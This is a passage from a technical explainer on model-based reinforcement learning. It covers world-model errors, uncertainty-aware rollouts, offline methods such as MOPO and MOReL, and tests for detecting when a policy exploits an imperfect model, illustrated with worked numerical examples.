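The first fault is a mismatch in scale between the state and the reward. MBPO's model predicts both as one list of numbers, and training reduces the combined error. If the state variables cover a much wider range than the reward, the model can reduce this error while learning very little about the reward. On the task where the humanoid had to stand, predicted rewards clustered near zero, although the recorded rewards were much higher. Because 95% of each batch was imagined, the critic learned to predict almost no reward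 from any state. On some tasks its estimates fell to around minus 100 million, even though rewards in the Control Suite are never negative. Such low estimates tend to last, as they did for the undiscovered shortcut in Sutton's maze.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil rescaled each predicted quantity using its own mean and spread. The model then learned the rewards almost perfectly and the policy began to improve, although it still performed worse than SAC's.

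The other fault is that MBPO's model predicts the change in the state, s′ − s, instead of the next state, s′. This is common practice because most quantities change little from one step to the next. With this target, however, the model's predicted variance was far higher on the humanoid task than on Gym's Walker2d. Predicting s′ directly, together with rescaling, reduced the variance and raised returns further.

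Each variance comparison shows only one representative training run. A test on all seven failed tasks, with three runs per setting, gives stronger evidence. Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left performance close to random. Together they produced strong results on five tasks, three with the humanoid and two with a four-legged robot. On those five tasks, the repaired MBPO beat SAC with the same settings, and on the six Gym tasks it did as well as the original MBPO.

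The repaired MBPO still fails on both hopper tasks. This robot has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground, and a normal distribution represents such jumps badly because it has only one peak. Without the sensor, the repaired MBPO matched SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Two other variants of MBPO use disagreement within the ensemble to filter out doubtful transitions. On the standing humanoid, both failed until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil gave them the repaired model, possibly because the networks in an ensemble all predict the same badly scaled targets, so their reward predictions can be wrong without disagreeing.

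The diagnosis doesn't explain the earlier test with the simulator. The simulator is a perfect model and has neither fault, yet MBPO often did no better than SAC when using it. With a repaired but imperfect model, MBPO outperformed SAC on five tasks. This difference may be partly because the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

### When the imagined state has a false value

Even with accurate rewards and short rollouts, imagined updates can be wrong because they use the value of a state the model has wrongly predicted. Suppose the model of Sutton's maze wrongly predicts that moving left from a certain cell takes the agent inside a barrier. The agent has never been there, so the value of that position comes only from the initial settings or the network's generalisation. If that value is 1, an imagined update makes moving left worth 0.95, while the real route from the start is worth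 only 0.51. The agent walks into the barrier and stays where it is. Real attempts lower the estimate, but further imagined updates raise it again.

The rollout in this example is a single step, so making it shorter can't help. Shorter rollouts also rely less on the model and more on the value estimate. When MBPO updates its critic from an imagined transition, the target is roughly r + γQ(s′, a′). With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, the predicted reward makes up 1% of this target, and the value of the imagined state makes up the other 99%.

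In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) proposed that updating the values of real states towards those of imagined states, which they call *hallucinated* values, impedes learning. To test this, they built BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a surrounding border that the agent can't enter. They gave the agent a model that was correct except that it allowed moves into the border, and set every initial value to 1.

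Five versions of Dyna each ran for 250,000 steps, with results averaged over 30 runs. The three that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states improved a little and then stalled, because the agents kept heading for the border. The other two avoided such updates and collected far more reward.

Both successful versions run the model backwards from real states, as van Hasselt and colleagues had suggested. One takes a single step back. The other, which Aminmansour and colleagues introduced, takes several steps back and adds up the predicted rewards along the way. The sum always ends with the value of a real state.

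BorderWorld was designed to produce the problem, so the researchers also tried three small standard tasks with models learned from data. On Catcher and PuddleWorld, the three suspect versions did worse than Q-learning without a model, but on CartPole two of them did better. The new method did best on all three. When the models kept learning during training, it kept its lead on Catcher and PuddleWorld, but the methods performed more similarly on CartPole.

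Running a model backwards is also difficult because which state probably came before the present one depends on the policy that collected the data, so the correct answer changes as the policy improves. Aminmansour and colleagues avoided this in part by collecting the initial data with a fixed policy. Their hypothesis can't hold in general, since MBPO updates the values of real states towards those of imagined ones and does well on Gym. Whether such updates do harm depends on how often the model predicts impossible states and what values the critic assigns to them.

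### DreamerV3

The Dreamer agents also rely on the values of imagined states and provide the strongest evidence that short rollouts can work across many kinds of task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third generation, DreamerV3, and *Nature* published a version in 2025.

Its world model compresses each input, such as a camera image, into a short code. It uses the codes and actions so far to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor and critic work only with the model's internal state. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded moment and runs for 16 steps. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, much longer than the rollout, so the critic has to estimate most of the return.

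The actor learns entirely from these rollouts. The critic learns from both the rollouts, which have a weight of 1, and recorded sequences with real rewards, which have a weight of 0.3. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the environment and the model keeps learning from the results, so the system as a whole still depends on a steady supply of real experience.

DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a curriculum of easier tasks. Collecting a diamond takes a long series of actions with few rewards along the way. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game, while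 the other algorithms they tested found none.

DreamerV3 also does well on the Control Suite, where MBPO broke down. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil credit it with state-of-the-art data efficiency there and present it as proof that their criticism doesn't apply to every agent of this kind. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as competitive on Atari 100K, where a tuned replay agent had matched SimPLe.

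### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 can correct its model whenever the policy runs into a mistake in it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, an agent that lacks this safeguard because it learns from a fixed collection of recordings, with no access to the environment during training. It learns to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

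Training has three phases. First, a large video model learns to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. It then learns to imitate the recorded players and to predict rewards for each task. In the last phase, the policy practises in imagined rollouts that start from moments in the recordings, and only the policy and the value estimate change. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated to cover newer systems), the recordings contain 2,500 hours of human play with labelled actions, and the last phase mixes in no real data.

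Several choices keep long rollouts stable. The video model predicts each clean frame directly, because a common alternative in video generation left small errors that built up. During rollouts, it also adds a little noise to its own earlier frames so that it relies less on their exact details. Talvitie's hallucinated replay had a similar purpose.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after training only on recordings. It did substantially better than VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI, with a hundredth of the data. But 2,500 hours of labelled play is still a lot, so the result doesn't show that imagined experience can make up for a small dataset. Being first is also weak evidence of reliability, because one success in many attempts would be enough.

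### What might explain the difference

DreamerV3 differs from MBPO in many ways, and there is evidence for only some of the possible explanations of MBPO's failure on the Control Suite. Compounding error can't be the cause, because MBPO's rollouts there were one step long, while DreamerV3's are 16 steps long. Working with a compressed code isn't enough to succeed, since ALM does that too and failed on six of the same tasks.

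The handling of scale has the best support. DreamerV3 passes many quantities through a function that behaves like a logarithm, so that 1 becomes 0.69 and 1,000 becomes 6.9. It also predicts rewards in a way that keeps their size from affecting the strength of the training signal. A large number in one part of the data is then less likely to outweigh a small reward in another. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil showed experimentally that rescaling the targets was necessary for MBPO to succeed on the tasks it had failed, but was sufficient only when combined with direct prediction. This makes scale a plausible reason for DreamerV3's success but doesn't prove it, because they changed MBPO and not Dreamer.

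Training the critic on real rewards is another possible explanation, because it could anchor the values that short rollouts depend on. Hafner and colleagues say they added it to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict. None of the experiments on MBPO isolates its effect.

For Dreamer 4, *Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler explanation, that a powerful model trained on large and varied data is accurate enough to replace the game. But Hafner and colleagues also penalise the policy for moving away from the behaviour it learned by imitation. This keeps it near situations covered by the recordings of human play, where the model was trained most and has fewer chances to be wrong. Obtaining diamonds alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the model would be for an agent that was free to try anything.

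## Using the model's uncertainty to limit its influence

Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play protects its policy from the model's errors, but it applies even where the model is accurate. A fixed rollout length also ignores where the model is accurate, so five imagined steps may be too many in one part of an environment and needlessly few in another. If an agent could estimate how unreliable its model is for each state and action, it could use the model freely where the estimate is low and rely on it less elsewhere. Most such methods estimate epistemic uncertainty and assume it tracks the model's error, which is not always true.

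### Gaussian processes in PILCO

PILCO, Deisenroth and Rasmussen's method from 2011, gets its estimate from a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical method that assigns probabilities to all the functions that might have produced the data. Near the data the plausible functions almost coincide, and further away they spread out. Suppose we have one exact measurement of an unknown function, at x = 0, and we assume that its values have a variance of 1 and change smoothly over distances of about 1. With the most common smoothness assumption, the variance of the prediction at x is

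1 − exp(−x²)

This is 0 at the measurement, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.63 at a distance of 1. At a distance of 3 it is nearly 1, so the measurement provides almost no information about the function there.

PILCO passes this uncertainty through the whole rollout. It approximates the state after each step with a normal distribution, which reflects both noise and uncertainty about the dynamics, and uses this distribution as the input for the next step. It then adjusts the policy to lower the expected cost. A policy that works under only one of the plausible dynamics functions has a high expected cost, because the average also includes the functions under which it fails. With this method, a real cart learned to swing up and balance a pole from less than 20 seconds of practice.

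The smoothness assumption is also the method's weakness. If a wall stands 0.2 away from the measurement, the formula still gives a variance of only 0.04 at the wall. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that Gaussian processes struggle with abrupt changes, such as a robot's foot touching the ground, and scale poorly to states with many variables. Neural networks can handle both, but they tend to overfit small datasets.

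### Disagreement in an ensemble

Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, combines two remedies. First, each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, so it can represent noise. Second, PETS uses five networks, each trained on its own resampled copy of the data. Each copy has as many transitions as the original but only about 63% of the distinct ones, because the sampling allows repeats. The networks should learn much the same thing where data are plentiful, but they may disagree where data are missing, because little constrains their predictions there.

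Suppose three such networks predict how far a cart will roll, in centimetres, on gravel and on ice. The recorded data contain many runs on gravel but none on ice.

| | Gravel | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 | 7.6, 10.0, 12.4 |
| Predicted standard deviation (the same for all three) | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Average predicted variance | 4.00 | 0.16 |
| Variance of the means | 0.01 | 3.84 |
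| Total | 4.01 | 4.00 |

The total variance is the same on both floors, so you can't tell them apart from the combined prediction alone. On gravel, nearly all of the variance is aleatoric, because every network predicts a similarly wide range of paths for the cart. Nearly all of it is epistemic on ice, where each network predicts a narrow range but the ranges differ. More data would remove most of the variance on ice but little of it on gravel.

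PETS plans each time it acts. It tries many action sequences in the model, simulates several copies of the robot under each, averages their rewards and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. Like PILCO, it averages over the possible dynamics and doesn't penalise uncertainty. On a simulated running robot, it needed an eighth as many real steps as SAC, the model-free algorithm inside MBPO, and it matched the final performance of model-free methods on several tasks.

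The error in a rollout also depends on how the networks take turns. Suppose a cart is actually standing still, but one network predicts that it drifts 1 cm to the right per step and another that it drifts 1 cm to the left. If the same network is used for a whole rollout, the simulated cart ends up 100 cm away after 100 steps. If the network is chosen at random at every step, as in MBPO, the drifts partly cancel and the cart typically ends up about 10 cm away. Switching reduces the error, but it also makes the networks' disagreement about the dynamics look like random jitter in the environment.

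### Stopping rollouts where the model is uncertain

MBPO generates data with an ensemble of models but doesn't use the disagreement between them to set the length of a rollout. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced MACURA, which checks this disagreement at every step and ends the rollout when it passes a threshold.

MACURA compares the predicted distributions of every pair of networks and averages the results. When the networks predict a single quantity with the same standard deviation σ, the score for a pair whose means differ by d is d²/(8σ²). In the cart example, the average score is 0.0006 on gravel and 9 on ice. A rollout could therefore continue over gravel, despite the noise, but would stop at the ice.

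MACURA adjusts the threshold during training. It starts many rollouts from recorded states, takes the level that 95% of the first-step scores stay below, averages this level over all rounds so far and multiplies it by a scaling factor. No rollout exceeds ten steps, because even small errors add up. On the simulated robots in Gym, MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most tasks, with the clearest gains on the four-legged Ant and the humanoid, and its final performance often exceeded SAC's. Some of that gain came from exploration noise rather than from the rollouts. In the main comparison, MACURA added random noise to its actions when exploring the environment and MBPO did not, and on the humanoid MACURA did substantially worse without the noise.

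The scaling factor also has to be chosen for each task. On the humanoid, a high value destabilised training, as one would expect if the policy exploits the model, but so did a low value. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the very strict filtering at low values leaves data so narrow that the critic overfits.

Its successor, Infoprop, also changes what happens inside the rollout. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that rollouts from switching networks spread out much more than real ones, for the reason that the drifting cart illustrates. Infoprop tries to keep the noise and remove the disagreement. For one quantity, let σ² be the estimated noise variance, D² the variance of the networks' means and μ their average. After drawing a next state ŝ in the usual way, Infoprop moves it towards the average:

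μ + K(ŝ − μ),  with K = σ²/(σ² + D²)

It then adds random noise with variance (1 − K)σ², which brings the total variance to σ². Suppose the draw is 12.5 and the average is 10. On gravel, K is 0.998, so the state stays at about 12.5 before the noise is added. On ice, K is 0.04, so the state moves to 10.1.

The small added noise reflects how much the networks' disagreement obscures what would have happened in the environment. Infoprop converts this noise into a measure of lost information and stops the rollout if the loss in one step, or the accumulated loss, is too large. On the hopping robot, this allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states still resembled those in the environment. Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA on several Gym tasks, but training was unstable on the humanoid.

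*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, describes a test on hardware. Infoprop was used to teach a small robot that balances on one wheel to race. After 11 minutes of real driving, the robot clearly outperformed a conventional controller that planned with a nonlinear model.

Moving states towards the networks' average prediction helps only if that average is right. Infoprop assumes that within the trusted region the networks' predictions scatter around the truth, so their errors cancel when averaged. If the real cart rolls 5 cm on ice, replacing an uncertain prediction of 12.5 cm with a confident prediction of 10.1 cm is no improvement.

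### A penalty for uncertain rewards

MACURA and Infoprop keep acting in the environment, so if they rely too much on the model in some region, the policy goes there and collects data that can correct the error. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed dataset, can't correct its errors this way. In Sutton's changing maze, overestimates were the harmless kind of error because the agent soon tested them, but an offline agent's overestimates aren't tested until the policy is deployed.

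Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, give this as their reason for adding caution to MBPO. They had first run MBPO unchanged on two offline tasks, where it did far better than SAC, so a model helps with a fixed record even without special protection. Their method, also called MOPO, trains the policy on a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a warehouse robot might have a record of trips along its usual aisle. The model predicts a reward of 4 for the aisle, with u = 0.1. It predicts a reward of 10, with u = 3, for a shortcut across a loading dock that the robot has never crossed.

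| λ | Aisle | Dock | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Dock |
| 1 | 3.9 | 7.0 | Dock |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.0 | Aisle |

The choice changes when λ is about 2.1. The record doesn't show whether the dock is really worth 10, and the penalty is the same either way.

As in the simulation lemma, with rewards between 0 and 1, a wrong prediction changes the expected value of the next state by at most its total variation error times 1/(1 − γ). If u never understates that error, setting λ = γ/(1 − γ) deducts enough at every imagined step to make the penalised return a lower bound on the real return. A policy that maximises this bound falls short of any other policy by at most 2λ times the uncertainty that the other policy would accumulate in the model, so it does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate.

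With γ = 0.99, this λ is 99. A prediction with an error of 1% then lowers the reward by 0.99, which cancels almost any reward. The proof also requires a u that never understates the error, but in practice Yu and colleagues replace it with a rule of thumb. Developers therefore tune λ, and the guarantee no longer applies. MOPO still substantially outperformed MBPO and earlier model-free methods on D4RL and on two tasks where the recorded data came from a different task.

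Accounts of MOPO differ on what u is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as typically the disagreement within an ensemble. The original method used the variance that the networks predict, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) confirms that the 2020 experiments tried only the largest such variance. In the cart example, this measure would penalise familiar gravel five times as heavily as unknown ice, based on the standard deviations. It probably worked because the simulated robots have almost no randomness, so a wide predicted spread mostly reflects a poor fit to the data. The difference between predicted variance and disagreement would matter more in a noisy environment. Later versions do use disagreement, including *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning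 Work* (2025), which applies the penalty to real robots.

### Ending the episode at the edge of the data

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues published *MOReL* at about the same time in 2020. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if the predictions of any two networks in the ensemble differ by more than a threshold, and as known otherwise. A known pair leads to the next state the model predicts, while an unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it can't leave and where the reward is very low.

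The absorbing state has to be worse than anything the agent could meet in the known region. If a robot gets a reward of -1 for every step it takes to reach a goal and the absorbing state gives a reward of 0, the best policy in the model is to go straight to the unknown region.

A simple case shows how the guarantee works. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the absorbing state pay 0 forever, and suppose that the model is exact for all known pairs. A policy then earns its true rewards until it first enters the unknown region, at step T, and nothing afterwards. Its return in the model can't exceed its real return, so optimisation can't favour a policy for false gains. The cost is that the model ignores everything good beyond the edge. The chosen policy may be worse than the best one by up to

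E[γᵀ] / (1 − γ)

where T is the step at which the best policy first leaves the known region. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 37 out of a possible 100 if that happens after 100 steps, but less than 1 if it happens after 500. The full theorem adds terms for errors inside the known region, for a mismatch in starting states and for imperfect optimisation. Kidambi and colleagues also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no offline method can do better in the worst case.

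MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy pass through a region where the model is uncertain if enough reward lies beyond it, whereas MOReL ends the episode at the first step classed as unknown. Yu and colleagues see MOPO's leniency as an advantage, though it helps only when the uncertain step turns out well.

### Caution without an uncertainty estimate

Two later methods do without an estimate of the model's uncertainty. Besides the usual updates to the critic, *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) lowers the critic's values for states and actions from imagined rollouts and raises them for recorded ones. If a state-action pair makes up 2% of both kinds of data, the two adjustments cancel, but if it makes up 2% of the imagined data and never occurs in the recorded data, only the downward adjustment remains.

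*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) trains the model to reduce the policy's reward while still fitting the recorded data, as the policy learns to increase that reward. In the warehouse, the recorded trips fix the value of the aisle but don't constrain the dock, so the model can learn to predict that the robot will get no reward there.

RAMBO comes close to a principle that much of this work shares. Write J(π, m) for the return of policy π in model m. Among all models that agree with the record, assume the worst one for whatever policy you pick:

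max over π of [ min over m of J(π, m) ]

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for these methods on the twelve walking and running records in D4RL. MOPO averages 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8, but the methods differ much more on some individual records. On one record of a mediocre hopping robot, MOPO scores 62.8 and the other two about 97, while on a record of a walking robot that includes expert data, MOPO scores 112.9 and RAMBO 68.3. Methods that don't estimate uncertainty evidently still require a choice about how cautious to be, because COMBO needs a strength for its pushes and RAMBO a weight for its adversary.

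### When every member is wrong in the same way

When the members of an ensemble disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, but they can also agree on a wrong prediction. A hundred factored models of the control panel with the jamming switch would all fit the recorded presses perfectly and all make the same mistake. Resampling the data wouldn't help, because every model would still treat the switches as independent.

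The assumptions that neural networks share are less explicit, but the networks in an ensemble normally have the same design, the same inputs and much the same data, so they can have the same faults. The badly scaled targets that made MBPO's disagreement filters fail on the humanoid may have been one such fault.

Some evidence suggests that the estimates work in ordinary conditions. In a two-dimensional pendulum, where Frauenknecht and colleagues could compute the true error everywhere, the regions of low disagreement matched the regions of low error. For a simulated running robot, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between uncertainty and error. That is high enough to be useful for filtering, but it is an average over many predictions, and an optimiser searches for the cases where the error is large and the estimated uncertainty is low.

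The choice of uncertainty estimator can determine whether a method works. When Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced MACURA's measure with one from an earlier algorithm, training on the humanoid diverged. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared estimators for offline learning, along with the number of networks, the rollout length and the strength of the penalty. They searched automatically for good combinations, and the best ones were very different from the settings researchers had chosen by hand and performed much better.

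An automatic search still needs a way to score each combination of settings. Ni and colleagues run the finished policies in the true environment and keep the settings that do best, which they say is common practice in offline benchmarks. This is easy in a simulator, but in a factory or a hospital it would require the trials that offline learning was meant to avoid. Published scores therefore overstate the performance that a developer with only recorded data could expect.

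### A failure that remains with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sims, Lu and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, and the performance of the existing offline methods they tested collapsed. If the penalties work by compensating for model error, a better model should have made them less necessary and improved the results.

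The cause is the short rollouts. In a corridor where the recorded data covers cells 1 to 5 and the model is perfect, a one-step rollout from cell 5 correctly arrives in cell 6. The agent uses the critic's value for cell 6 to update the value of cell 5, but no rollout starts in cell 6, so nothing updates its own value. If cell 6 is worthless but the critic values it at 10, then with γ = 0.99 the critic's value for cell 5 becomes 9.9, its value for cell 4 becomes 9.8, and the policy learns to walk to cell 6. Longer rollouts only move the problem further along the corridor. With rollouts of n steps, some states can be reached only on the last step. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states.

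Aminmansour and colleagues studied a similar effect in BorderWorld, but there the model predicted impossible moves. Here every prediction is correct, and the false value comes only from the critic. Because the agent learns offline, it can't correct that value by visiting cell 6.

This changes the explanation of why penalties help. States at the edge of reach tend to be far from the data, where the networks disagree, so a penalty on model uncertainty also keeps the policy away from them. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes and nothing corrects the critic's errors. Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods had mainly been solving this problem rather than the one they were designed for. Their method, RAVL, trains an ensemble of critics and uses a low estimate wherever the critics disagree, and it doesn't fail as the model improves.

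*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) also uses disagreement among critics, in an agent that plans when it acts. Its penalty is the standard deviation of the critics' values multiplied by their average, which scales the penalty to the task but, as written, turns it into a bonus when the average is negative. An ensemble of critics also needs much less compute than an ensemble of world models, because critics are small networks. Training five copies of a large video generator could take five times the compute of training one.

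### The case against pessimism

An agent that assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar can miss better options, which Ni and colleagues illustrate with a choice between two slot machines. The data include only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first. If the penalty for disagreement is strong enough, the agent plays the first machine forever, even if the second is better.

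Their alternative is to maximise the average return over the plausible models, where the conservative principle uses the minimum:

max over π of the average over m of J(π, m)

The policy's actions also depend on what has happened so far in the episode, so it can try the second machine a few times and switch back if the results are poor. Suppose the second machine pays out either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal chance, and ten plays are enough to tell which. Over 100 plays, compared with staying on the first machine, trying the second loses 3 payouts on average in the bad case and gains 30 in the good one. This argument assumes that mistakes do little harm. A robot that drives off a loading dock can't go back and try something else, and Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

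NEUBAY applies the idea to robots. It has an ensemble of 100 networks and uses a single one throughout each rollout, so that the policy can learn to recognise which kind of world it is in. Rollouts have no fixed length and stop only when the model's uncertainty exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the record. On most tasks, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

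The researchers then varied the penalty and the stopping rule separately. The scores are averages over the twelve D4RL walking and running records:

| Penalty strength λ | Score | Stop when uncertainty exceeds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | the maximum in the record | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 99.9% of the record | 69.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 99% of the record | 45.1 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 90% of the record | 22.5 |
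| 5 | 57.4 | | |

A mild penalty makes no difference on average and a strong one does harm. Stopping rollouts earlier is far worse. The edge-of-reach problem explains why, since shorter rollouts rely more on the critic. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.90 if a rollout stops after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. In the failed runs, the critic's values were far above the returns the policies earned. Stopping at the first sign of uncertainty is therefore a safeguard only if something else, such as new data or a penalty, limits the critic's overestimates.

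NEUBAY doesn't show that pessimism is obsolete. The best conservative method in each comparison still had a higher average:

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best conservative method using a model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robotic hand (Adroit) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour, where an agent has the most to gain from trying something else. On the 15 that recorded better behaviour but covered little else, it was among the best on only 3. It did poorly on one hopping-robot dataset, where adding a penalty raised its score from 54.2 to 105.8. A penalty also substantially improved its scores on two other datasets,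 but each of the three needed a different value of λ, which the researchers could identify only by running the policies in the true environment.

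## Detecting exploitation and repairing the model

A developer who can do a few runs in the true environment, like those NEUBAY's penalty required, can also use them to check whether training in the model is still improving the policy. If it isn't, the developer can try to correct the model instead of keeping the policy away from situations the model predicts poorly.

### Comparing imagined and real returns

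The direct test for exploitation is to freeze the policy at intervals during training, run it for some episodes in the model and in the environment, and compare the average returns. If the imagined return keeps rising while the real one levels off or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the model's errors.

Imagined episodes are cheap, so the precision of the test depends on the number of real ones. In the Doom experiment, the controller trained at a temperature of 1.00 survived for 1,145 steps on average in the imagined game and 868 in the real one, where the standard deviation was 511. The average of n real episodes has a standard error of 511/√n. The gap of 277 steps is two standard errors wide when

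2 × 511/√n = 277,  so  n = (1,022/277)² ≈ 13.6

That makes 14 episodes. But a developer who runs exactly 14 will see a gap that wide only about half the time, because random variation makes the measured gap smaller than the true one in half of such tests. With 28 episodes the probability rises to about 80%. At a temperature of 0.10, where the gap was 1,893 steps and the standard deviation 58, two or three episodes would be enough. Frequent testing brings false alarms, because even when there is no gap, the imagined return will appear more than two standard errors too high in about one test in 44.

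The imagined and real episodes being compared should start from the same situations and run to the end. The return that an agent like DreamerV3 optimises in imagination is unsuitable for this comparison because it includes the critic's estimate of later rewards. If it differs from the real return, a developer can't tell whether the error comes from the model or the critic.

### A gap is not yet a reversal

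A model that makes every route through the maze look two moves shorter fails this test for every policy, but an agent trained in it still finds the best route. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as a reversed ranking of two policies, so the gap here is prediction error, not exploitation.

The test can also miss cases where the model ranks two routes in the wrong order. The model's error about the icy cell led the agent to choose the dry route, which was slightly worse but whose value the model had predicted correctly. A developer who tests the agent's chosen policy therefore finds no gap between its predicted and actual value.

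It is better to test two policies, and training supplies a natural pair: the policy before and after a stretch of practice in the model. If the later policy scores higher in the model and lower in the environment, the pair is reversed, and the developer can go back to the earlier policy. This costs more, because both real averages are now uncertain. To make a real difference of 277 steps two standard errors wide, with the same spread as in Doom, takes 28 episodes per policy, or 56 in all. (Starting both policies from the same situations usually reduces the number.)

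By this standard, the published Doom scores show large gaps but no reversed pair. A reversal would require two controllers scored in the same imagined game, but Ha and Schmidhuber scored each controller at its own temperature, and each temperature amounts to a different model.

### An imagined reward fifty times too high

In *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) tracked the gap through training for DreamerV3 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and rewards are rare. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and hasn't been peer-reviewed. The figures are averages over five training runs. The ratios in the fourth column are calculated from the two columns before it.

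| Real steps | Imagined reward | Reward in the replayed data | Ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 | 0.15 |

Khassanov's main result is that the imagined reward reaches about 50 times the real one at 500,000 steps. The ratio was already 50 at 100,000 steps, and only the absolute gap grew after that. The real reward is measured on replayed data collected by earlier policies, so it isn't quite the current policy's return. Separate evaluations show that the agent failed at the task, with returns below 0.05 throughout. They don't show a reversal, because the agent never learned the task and its returns had little room to fall. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the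 gap stayed below 0.05, which suggests that the large gap arose because the model had trouble learning a reward that rarely appeared in its data.

The preprint also proposes an early warning sign. DreamerV3's model predicts the code for the next observation before the observation arrives, then revises the prediction afterwards. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures the size of this revision, so a low value means that real observations differ little from what the model predicted. According to Khassanov, the KL divergence drops sharply about 50,000 steps before the gap appears, with a correlation of −0.91.

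There are good reasons to doubt this. The published table has one row per 100,000 steps, which is too coarse to show a lag of 50,000 steps. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will also correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Over the six rows above, the gap has a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps, so the step count alone would predict the gap at least as well as the proposed alarm. The KL divergence also falls when a model is simply getting better. Khassanov proposes three remedies and predicts that together they would shrink the gap about 14-fold, but has not measured their combined effect.

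### Surprise and disagreement

Surprise is more useful when measured at each step. If the model gave an event the probability p, the surprise when it happens is −ln p. Suppose the maze model gives a probability of 0.999 to the agent passing through the false opening beside the goal, and 0.001 to it staying where it is. When the agent tries the opening and stays where it is, the surprise is −ln 0.001, about 6.9. If the model gives a slide on the icy cell a probability of 0.3, the surprise when the agent slides is only 1.2. A single attempt is therefore enough to detect the false opening, without averaging over whole episodes.

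Randomness is a problem here too, because the board of flickering lamps is surprising at every step, however accurate the model of the maze is. So is a broken camera. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses surprise to reject faulty sensor readings, which preserved the performance of agents under several kinds of noise in simulated driving and safety tasks. But the size of the surprise doesn't show whether the sensor or the model is wrong. Rejecting surprising readings is sensible if the sensor is wrong, but if the model is wrong, the agent throws away the readings that could correct it and keeps its mistake.

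Measuring ensemble disagreement requires no steps in the real environment. Developers can run the current policy in the model and compare the disagreement along its rollouts with the usual level on recorded data. Rising disagreement suggests that the policy is moving into states that the model's training data covers poorly.

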